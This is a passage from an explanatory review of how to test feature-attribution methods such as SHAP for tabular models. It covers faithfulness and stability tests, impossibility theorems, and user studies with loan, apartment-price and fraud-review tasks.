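Deleting features in the order TreeSHAP ranked them did more damage than deleting them at random at every step on both datasets, but rankings by permutation importance and split gain did about as well as TreeSHAP's. Padi and colleagues therefore claim only that a reasonable ranking beats chance, not that Shapley values are especially faithful.

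Padi and colleagues also deleted whole themes, and the results suggest that some columns can stand in for each other. In the 2009 data, deleting the top-ranked column, question difficulty, lowered the AUC from 0.786 to 0.763. Deleting the second-ranked column as well lowered it by only another 0.006. When they instead deleted question difficulty and the sixth-ranked column, skill difficulty, the additional drop was 0.018. Skill difficulty is how often students get questions on that skill right, so a retrained model can probably use it as a partial substitute for question difficulty. Padi and colleagues acknowledge that a steady fall in accuracy as columns are deleted doesn't rule out this kind of overlap.

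Deletion tests can also expose errors in the data. An early version of the study encoded skill difficulty in a way that revealed each training row's answer. Skill difficulty then received about 36% of all the attribution, while the AUC on new students dropped from about 0.77 to 0.63. The deletion test failed until the researchers fixed the encoding. In the original 2009 file, duplicated rows leaked answers into the column for recent accuracy, which ranked first. The AUC was 0.805 after one deletion and 0.816 after three, so the model improved as it lost columns ranked as important. After the duplicates were removed, recent accuracy ranked fifth and the AUC fell at every step.

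All these results concern the ranking for a whole dataset. Padi and colleagues did not test whether explanations of individual students' predictions were faithful, and they consider that test the most important remaining work.

### Models with a known answer

A deletion test can show that a ranking is roughly right, but not that each attribution is the right size. Checking the sizes requires a model whose workings are known. A safe way to get one is to keep the real table, with its correlations, and replace the model with a formula written by hand. The analyst then knows which columns, groups or concepts a correct explanation should include. Training a model on synthetic data isn't always enough, because the rule that generated the outcome doesn't determine which of two identical columns the model will use. A method that fails on a simple formula is unlikely to be reliable on the real model,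 though one that passes may still fail on more complicated interactions.

The known answer also has to match the question being asked. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *φ-Table* that a column can have high SHAP importance without pushing predictions in any consistent direction. An example is the formula $x_1^2 - 1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal columns. The average size of the SHAP values is 0.97 for $x_1$ and 0.80 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ ranks first. But the best straight-line fit gives $x_1$ a weight of zero, because high and low values of $x_1$ raise the output equally.

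The φ-table lists such weights next to the SHAP importances, and also shows how well the straight-line fit reproduces the model. In this example the fit explains only a third of the variance in the model's output, too little for readers to rely on the weights.

### Stability when the model is refitted

The analyst should first measure how much the scores change between runs of the software on the same model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) ran KernelSHAP 20 times, with different reference rows, on a neural network trained on breast cancer data with 30 columns. In more than a tenth of the runs, 11% of the pairs of columns changed order. Across 20 separately trained networks, the figure was 87%. Using four times as many reference rows cut the first figure to 4%, but more reference rows can't remove differences between models.

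Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models rely on two columns in opposite orders. A complete ranking puts every pair of columns in order, without ties. A ranking that stays the same when one model replaces the other is wrong about one of them, so a faithful ranking has to change and isn't stable. The ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it reports the two columns as tied.

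The theorem applies only when such models exist, which usually requires two columns to be correlated and about equally important. In 50 boosted-tree models of the breast cancer data, two measures of size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected if their order were random. In Lending Club loan data, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much and their order was stable.

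Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of these, at least one correlated pair had a flip rate above 10%. Flip rates can overstate how unstable the models are if the test rows also change between runs. On the breast cancer data, 37% of pairs were unstable when the test rows changed and 23% when they stayed the same.

If the gap between two columns' importances varies across models in a bell curve, with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the flip rate is

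$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap half as large as its standard deviation gives a flip rate of about 31%. Averaging the importances over 25 models makes $\sigma$ five times smaller, which cuts the rate to 0.6%. If the columns are truly interchangeable, $\Delta$ is zero and averaging never settles their order. For the two size measures in the breast cancer data, averages of 25 models still had a flip rate of 30%.

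Averaging explanations across models also changes what they explain. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with 25 models and several correlated income columns, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used. Averaging gave every applicant a stable reason, but a lender that decided with one model still has to explain that model. An unstable explanation can still be faithful to the model it describes, though it may not hold for another.

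High stability can also mean that the runs were too similar. Padi and colleagues report rank correlations of at least 0.99 across 15 runs. But their seed numbering produced only seven different splits of the students, and their settings left out the random sampling of rows and columns that makes boosted trees vary between runs.

### Agreement between methods

Explanation methods often rank the columns differently for the same prediction. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. Agreement between methods is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model, because the methods can share a flaw, such as evaluating the model on impossible rows. Methods can also disagree because they measure different things, as interventional and conditional Shapley values do, and then both can be right.

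A single measure of agreement can also hide a difference that matters to readers. In Padi and colleagues' 2009 data, the interventional and path-dependent versions of TreeSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.9945, yet they ranked different columns second. Swapping the first and second of 13 columns would alone give this correlation. Someone who will show applicants their top two reasons should compare the top two directly.

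When explanation methods disagree, the analyst should first check that they used the same baseline and the same form of the columns. If they did, the analyst can use a deletion test or a hand-written formula, but not a majority vote among the methods, to see which ranking is closer to what the model does.

### Equal attributions for opposite behaviour

Even accurately calculated attributions can't answer some questions about a model. Suppose two lending models use only income. Both give 10 points to the baseline applicant, who earns 30,000, and 20 points to an applicant who earns 50,000. Between 45,000 and 55,000, each extra 1,000 of income raises the first model's score by 1 point and lowers the second model's score by 1 point. Income gets an attribution of +10 for the second applicant in both models, so the applicant can't tell from the attribution whether a small raise would help.

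*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this to every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of one-column functions, each column gets the attribution its function would get alone. SHAP has both properties.

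The theorem concerns how a model behaves when one column varies within a small range around its current value. It makes two assumptions:

- The column is continuous, and the baseline includes some values outside that range.
- The possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple piecewise linear shapes outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

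Now take any two behaviours, such as rising and falling, and any rule for telling them apart from the attributions alone. Let sensitivity be the rule's chance of recognising the first behaviour and specificity its chance of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1. The proof builds pairs of models like the two lending models. They behave differently near the applicant, but their differences elsewhere make their attributions equal. The result also holds for groups of columns, so grouping doesn't avoid it.

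This worst-case result doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets. They then tested whether attributions could predict if raising a column slightly would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the column. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple gradients, which measure the slope at the applicant's own values, sometimes did much better. The study did not test tree ensembles.

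Income added 10 points compared with someone who earns 30,000, so SHAP's +10 is correct for that comparison. It is fair to defend the number by saying that SHAP was never meant to answer these questions, but that doesn't justify telling an applicant that a positive attribution means more income would help.

The theorem also doesn't cover linear models, where you can work out the slope from the attribution and the baseline. It applies to additive models with curves, such as the two lending models, but plotting the curve shows the slope, which can't be read from the attribution.

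Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. One extra prediction, for an income of 51,000, distinguishes the two lending models. Checking many columns together takes more predictions. For ten columns and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, they estimate that about 20,000 predictions would detect a meaningful sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

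### No credit for the column that decides

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) built classifiers in which SHAP gives a score of zero to the only column that decides a prediction and nonzero scores to columns irrelevant to it. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a version small enough to check by hand, with two columns and four equally likely rows.

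| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row to explain is (1, 1). The average prediction is 0.75. It becomes 1 if only $x_1$ is known and 1.25 if only $x_2$ is known, so the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0 \qquad\qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

But when $x_1$ is 1, the prediction is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. Létoffé and colleagues call a column relevant if it belongs to a set of columns whose values guarantee the prediction, and removing any column from the set would break that guarantee. Here the only such set contains just $x_1$, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant.

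These calculations assume that the columns are independent and that all their values are equally likely. The interventional and conditional rules therefore give the same attributions, so switching between them can't help. The attributions are also exact, so sampling error isn't the cause.

Létoffé and colleagues answer several possible objections to the original examples, including that those classifiers treated class labels as numbers and that such cases might be rare. They prove that arbitrarily many yes-or-no classifiers have at least some of these problems. They also construct models with continuous outputs in which the relevant column gets zero credit and the irrelevant one gets some, including models whose output can't change abruptly. These results don't establish how common the problem is among models trained on real data.

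Another objection is that SHAP and the logical definition measure different things. The SHAP score of zero for $x_1$ is the average of two effects, +0.25 when nothing else is known and −0.25 when $x_2$ is known. The score for $x_2$ reflects the rise in the expected prediction when $x_2$ becomes known and $x_1$ is still unknown. Both scores are correct, but the zero does not mean that $x_1$ made no difference. Editing the row to change $x_1$ to 0 moves the prediction from 1 to 1.5, while changing $x_2$ to 0 leaves it at 1.

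*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) outlines corrected SHAP scores, which keep the Shapley formula but use a value function based on logic. One simple value function is 1 if the known columns guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the example, this gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, as the logical definition requires.

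These simple scores don't show whether a column raised or lowered the prediction, and for numerical outputs someone has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. A guarantee also has to hold for every combination of values, including impossible ones. If $x_2$ copies $x_1$ and the model computes $x_1 + x_2$, then $x_1$ determines the prediction for every real row, but $x_1$ doesn't guarantee the prediction under this definition because $x_2$ can vary freely.

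### What to do when a test fails

If scores change when the analyst reruns the software on the same model, or are wrong for a hand-written formula, the problem is in the estimate. More samples or an exact method such as TreeSHAP may fix it. If accuracy improves after the analyst deletes the top-ranked columns, the analyst should first check for a leak in the data, because a better explanation method would only describe the faulty model more accurately.

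Single columns may be the wrong unit if deleting either of two columns barely lowers accuracy but deleting both lowers it a lot, or if the two swap places in the importance ranking whenever someone refits the model. The analyst should then group them and repeat the tests on the group. If accuracy depends on how a concept's score varies among cases where the concept is present, the cause may be concept leakage, and renaming the concept won't help.

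Attribution scores can pass every test and still be the wrong information for the reader's question. An applicant who asks whether earning 1,000 more would change the decision needs a new prediction made with the higher income. An auditor who asks whether the model would treat a woman differently if only the sex column changed can edit that column across many rows and report how many decisions change. These answers cover less than a full list of attributions, but anyone with access to the model can check them.

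## Checking whether an explanation helps the people who use it

A loan officer who sees accurate column scores may make the same decisions as before, only more slowly. Finding out whether an explanation is useful requires measuring how well people do a task with and without the explanation.

### Choosing the task and the comparison

The best test of an explanation uses the task it is meant for. If fraud analysts will use it to accept or reject orders, the test should have fraud analysts accept or reject real orders. Many researchers instead ask people to predict the model's output, a task called simulation. A developer may need that skill, but few other people do. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which success at simulation did not predict how much explanations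 helped people with a real decision.

The task must also leave room for people to improve. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) had people judge which university students were likely to drop out. In a preliminary study to check the difficulty, people got slightly under 70% of cases right, and the paper limited its model to the same accuracy. If the model were almost always right, people could just copy it, and an explanation would add little.

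A test needs at least three conditions: the case alone, the case with the prediction, and the case with the prediction and the explanation. Suppose people are right 70% of the time in the first condition and 80% in the other two. The system adds 10 points, but the explanation adds nothing. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a 2018 study of five anaesthetists for leaving out the prediction-only condition. The anaesthetists anticipated low blood oxygen better with a model and its SHAP explanations than without them, but we can't tell from the study whether the predictions alone would have helped as much.

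A fourth condition, in which people see a fake explanation, tests whether an explanation's content matters or whether people just think harder when they have more to look at. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. Highlighting random words also improved their decisions.

The test needs to include some predictions that the model gets wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time, people who always follow it are also right 80% of the time. People who follow 90% of its correct predictions and overrule 40% of its wrong ones have the same accuracy, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Only the second group catches any errors, so the study needs to report results separately for correct and wrong predictions.

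User ratings are worth collecting because they can expose confusing names and charts, as the screeners' comments did in the child welfare project, but they can't show that an explanation helps anyone make better decisions. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), for example, tested explanation software on 20 people and measured usability and satisfaction. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) asked people to rate pairs of written SHAP explanations, one using columns chosen only for being informative and the other using columns chosen for being understandable as well.

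### Apartment prices and visible weights

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight columns for each apartment, including floor area and distance from the subway. The model used two of the columns for some people and all eight for others. Some people saw the model's weights, while others saw only its prediction. For ordinary apartments, every version made the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

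The first experiment had 1,250 people, including a group with no model. Those who saw the weights of the two-column model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-column black box followed theirs, and their price estimates were no better. All the groups with a model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than the group without one, although on average they would have done better by copying the model's prediction.

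The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. On a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, the group without a model was the most accurate, and the groups that saw the weights were the least accurate.

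A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole US, gave similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and showing the weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth, with 800 people, showing the weights did harm again, but not when a message warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. They suggest flagging unusual cases automatically and asking people for their own estimate first. A lender could try both with loan officers.

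On ordinary apartments, the eight-column model with visible weights was the hardest to predict, and people who used it made the largest errors. Correlated columns may be part of the reason. The total number of rooms had a negative weight, which offset its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and people may have taken that for a mistake. The experiments tested a linear model's weights rather than attributions for individual predictions, so SHAP charts might have a different effect.

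### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students, using census records and film reviews. The students predicted a model's outputs, studied explanations, and then predicted the same outputs again. In some tests they predicted the output for a new case, and in others the output after someone had edited a case. The model was wrong on half of the original cases, so students couldn't do well only by working out the correct answer, such as a person's true income.

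The students' accuracy on the census data was about 71% before they saw explanations. The table shows how much it changed afterwards and how the students rated each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (column weights) | +11.3 | 2.4 to 20.1 | 5.4 |
| Steps that would change the prediction | +5.3 | −4.8 to 15.4 | 4.6 |
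| Anchor (a rule) | +5.0 | −3.6 to 13.6 | 5.0 |
| Prototype (a similar case) | +1.7 | −8.4 to 11.8 | 4.2 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | −10.0 to 10.6 | 5.1 |

Only LIME's gain was statistically significant. This gain is the best evidence here in favour of column scores, but it isn't strong. Hase and Bansal tested ten combinations of explanation and dataset, and even if none of them had any effect, about one such experiment in eight would produce at least one result this convincing by chance. The intervals in the table also overlap too much to show that LIME is better than a rule.

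Prototypes did better when students had to predict the effect of an edit, with a gain of 9.5 points on the census data and film reviews combined. The prototypes were part of a separate model built to use them, so the comparison with LIME isn't exact.

The students' ratings did not predict whether an explanation had helped. On the census data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. The combined explanation received the second-highest rating but had almost no effect.

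### Data scientists and planted faults

Developers might be expected to do better, since they know how models work. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists explore a model of census incomes. Six used an additive model with its curves, and five used SHAP with boosted trees. The researchers had planted problems in the data that resemble those in real tables:

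- Two columns recorded the same education level, which split its importance between them. Three people noticed.
- Working hours came in arbitrary ranges. Three people noticed.
- For a tenth of the high earners, the average age of 38 had replaced the real age. Four people noticed.
- One type of employer appeared under three names. One person noticed.

The data scientists found an average of 2.5 out of six problems, two of which were easier than the rest. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike in income at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

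Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half of them saw charts with the column names rearranged so that the least important columns appeared most important. They found the model less reasonable than people who saw the correct charts did, but were about as willing to deploy it. Only 5.6% of all participants could accurately say what the scores in a local explanation measured, and more than half did not understand them at all. A test of usefulness should therefore include a question about what the numbers mean, because a poor result could otherwise come from the chart rather than from the choice of columns as units.

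People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP read theirs. This supports using models with readable curves, but the charts also differed in design, which may account for some of the gap.

### Fraud analysts at work

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, using real orders from an online retailer. The analysts first saw only each order's details, then also the model's risk score, and finally the six columns with the largest attributions as well. All the orders were ones the model was unsure about, because those are the ones analysts review.

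Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Half of the orders in the first study were fraudulent, but the second study used the true share of 15% and let analysts pass suspicious orders to a senior colleague. It also added two kinds of fake explanation, one showing random columns and the other showing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of the order.

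The second study's main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. It estimated that missing a fraudulent order cost nearly four times as much as rejecting a genuine order of the same value.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Seconds per order, first study | Accuracy, second study | Seconds per order, second study | Revenue lost, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
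| Order details | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With random columns | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant columns | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

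In the second study, the score alone made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down again without improving their decisions, and fake explanations did about as well as real ones. Analysts were nevertheless certain of more of their decisions with real explanations (27% with TreeSHAP and 36% with LIME) than with the score alone (24%).

Accuracy would have been a poor main measure. At a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. But if all orders had the same value, that analyst would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than any loss in the table. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest loss, although its differences from the score alone were not statistically significant.

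Jesus and colleagues report that in the first study, the gain in accuracy from explanations over the score alone was not significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues say that the study found a significant gain. The two studies therefore don't conflict about explanations, but they do conflict about the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by nearly 6 in the second. The unrealistic fraud rate may explain this difference, because analysts who expect little fraud would approve too many orders when half are fraudulent.

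The second study can't rule out a small benefit. With 500 orders per condition, an accuracy difference of less than about 5 points wouldn't count as significant. Analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with the fake explanations last, so by then they may have learned to ignore explanations. One analyst described ignoring an explanation when it made no sense. The analysts also said that explanations pointed them to parts of the data worth checking. They wanted the interface to bring those parts together and to show how reliable similar explanations had been.

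A larger study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, has since reached a similar result. In it, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets with either one of eight kinds of Shapley value or no explanation. None of the eight improved the reviewers' accuracy, but explanations consistently raised their confidence. The usual automatic measures, including deletion tests and how few columns an explanation relies on, did not reliably predict which explanations people would find clear or useful. Deletion tests are still worth running to check faithfulness, but they can't replace testing with people.

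The paper treats higher confidence without higher accuracy as a warning sign of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Proving that bias also requires measuring how often people accept wrong predictions with and without the explanation.

### Whether concepts help more

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on concepts, although it used emails and photographs instead of tables. In one study, 363 people decided whether emails were fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten cases, and the model was right about eight of them.

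| What people saw | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| The case only | 76% | 73% |
| The prediction | 81% | 79% |
| The prediction and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The prediction and six concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Concepts did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy in either study, compared with the prediction alone. They did seem to help people catch the model's errors on the emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw concepts they couldn't change were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction.

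Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models can help more than a prediction alone if the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use them. The evidence for the last condition is weak. In the bird study, 30 of the 86 people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy to 86%, which is higher than with the prediction alone by a barely statistically significant margin. But the 30 may have been less careful, and the researchers couldn't remove equally careless people from the prediction-only group. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion made no difference in the email study.

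People corrected only a third of the concepts that the model had got wrong, even though the concepts were as visible as a striped chest. A loan officer could similarly check a concept such as "heavy debt" if the explanation gave its definition and the applicant's figures. A concept that rests on an analyst's judgement, such as "suspicious email", would be harder to check. None of these studies tested either kind of concept on tabular data.

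None of these experiments tests scores for groups of columns, so none compares column, group and concept explanations of the same predictions from the same table. Hase and Bansal come closest, but their alternatives to column weights were rules, similar cases and paths to a different prediction.

### Evidence from other data and from psychology

Without a direct comparison, supporters of concepts often rely on studies of other kinds of data. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite experiments in which attributions led people to accept wrong predictions. The study researchers usually cite for this, by Bansal and others in 2021, used text. Karolczak and Stefanowski also cite a study in which people preferred examples to attributions and understood the examples better, but it used images, text and audio.

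These results may not carry over to tables, because people can't take in a row at a glance as they can a picture. Karolczak and Stefanowski accept that this is a problem for whole rows but hope that prototypical parts, which use only a few columns, will avoid it.

The argument from working memory is also still a hypothesis. It predicts that replacing many columns with a few concepts will help, and the poor results of the eight-column apartment model fit that prediction. But in the fourth apartment experiment, showing people just two weights made them miss the model's mistakes. A limit of about seven items doesn't obviously explain that, even though people also had the eight column values in front of them. The warning message helped by directing people's attention, without removing any information.

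Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Karolczak and Stefanowski want explanations to suit fast thinking. They expect people to recognise a familiar concept immediately, and to slow down and investigate when the concept doesn't fit the case. Kaur and colleagues use the same theory but want tools that make people think slowly from the start, because the data scientists they studied accepted charts too quickly. An experimenter could test the two views by attaching a plausible but wrong concept to some predictions and counting how many people notice.

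### Comparing the three units on one table

A fair comparison would use one model and one set of predictions. Some people would see only the case, and some would also see the prediction. The rest would see the case, the prediction and one of four explanations (column scores, group scores, concepts or a fake explanation). The concepts would have to describe the same model as the other explanations, because a concept bottleneck model would make different predictions. All the explanations should also contain the same number of items, or a concept explanation might do better only because it is shorter. Repeating the test on tables with 10 and 100 columns would show whether concepts help more when there are more columns, as the memory argument implies.

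The experiment would need about 900 decisions in each condition to reliably detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 85%, and more if each person makes many of them. Detecting the same improvement on cases the model gets wrong would take at least as many decisions on those cases alone. If the model is wrong in a fifth of cases, that means about 4,500 decisions per condition, unless the experimenter deliberately includes more of the model's mistakes and tells participants how common they are.
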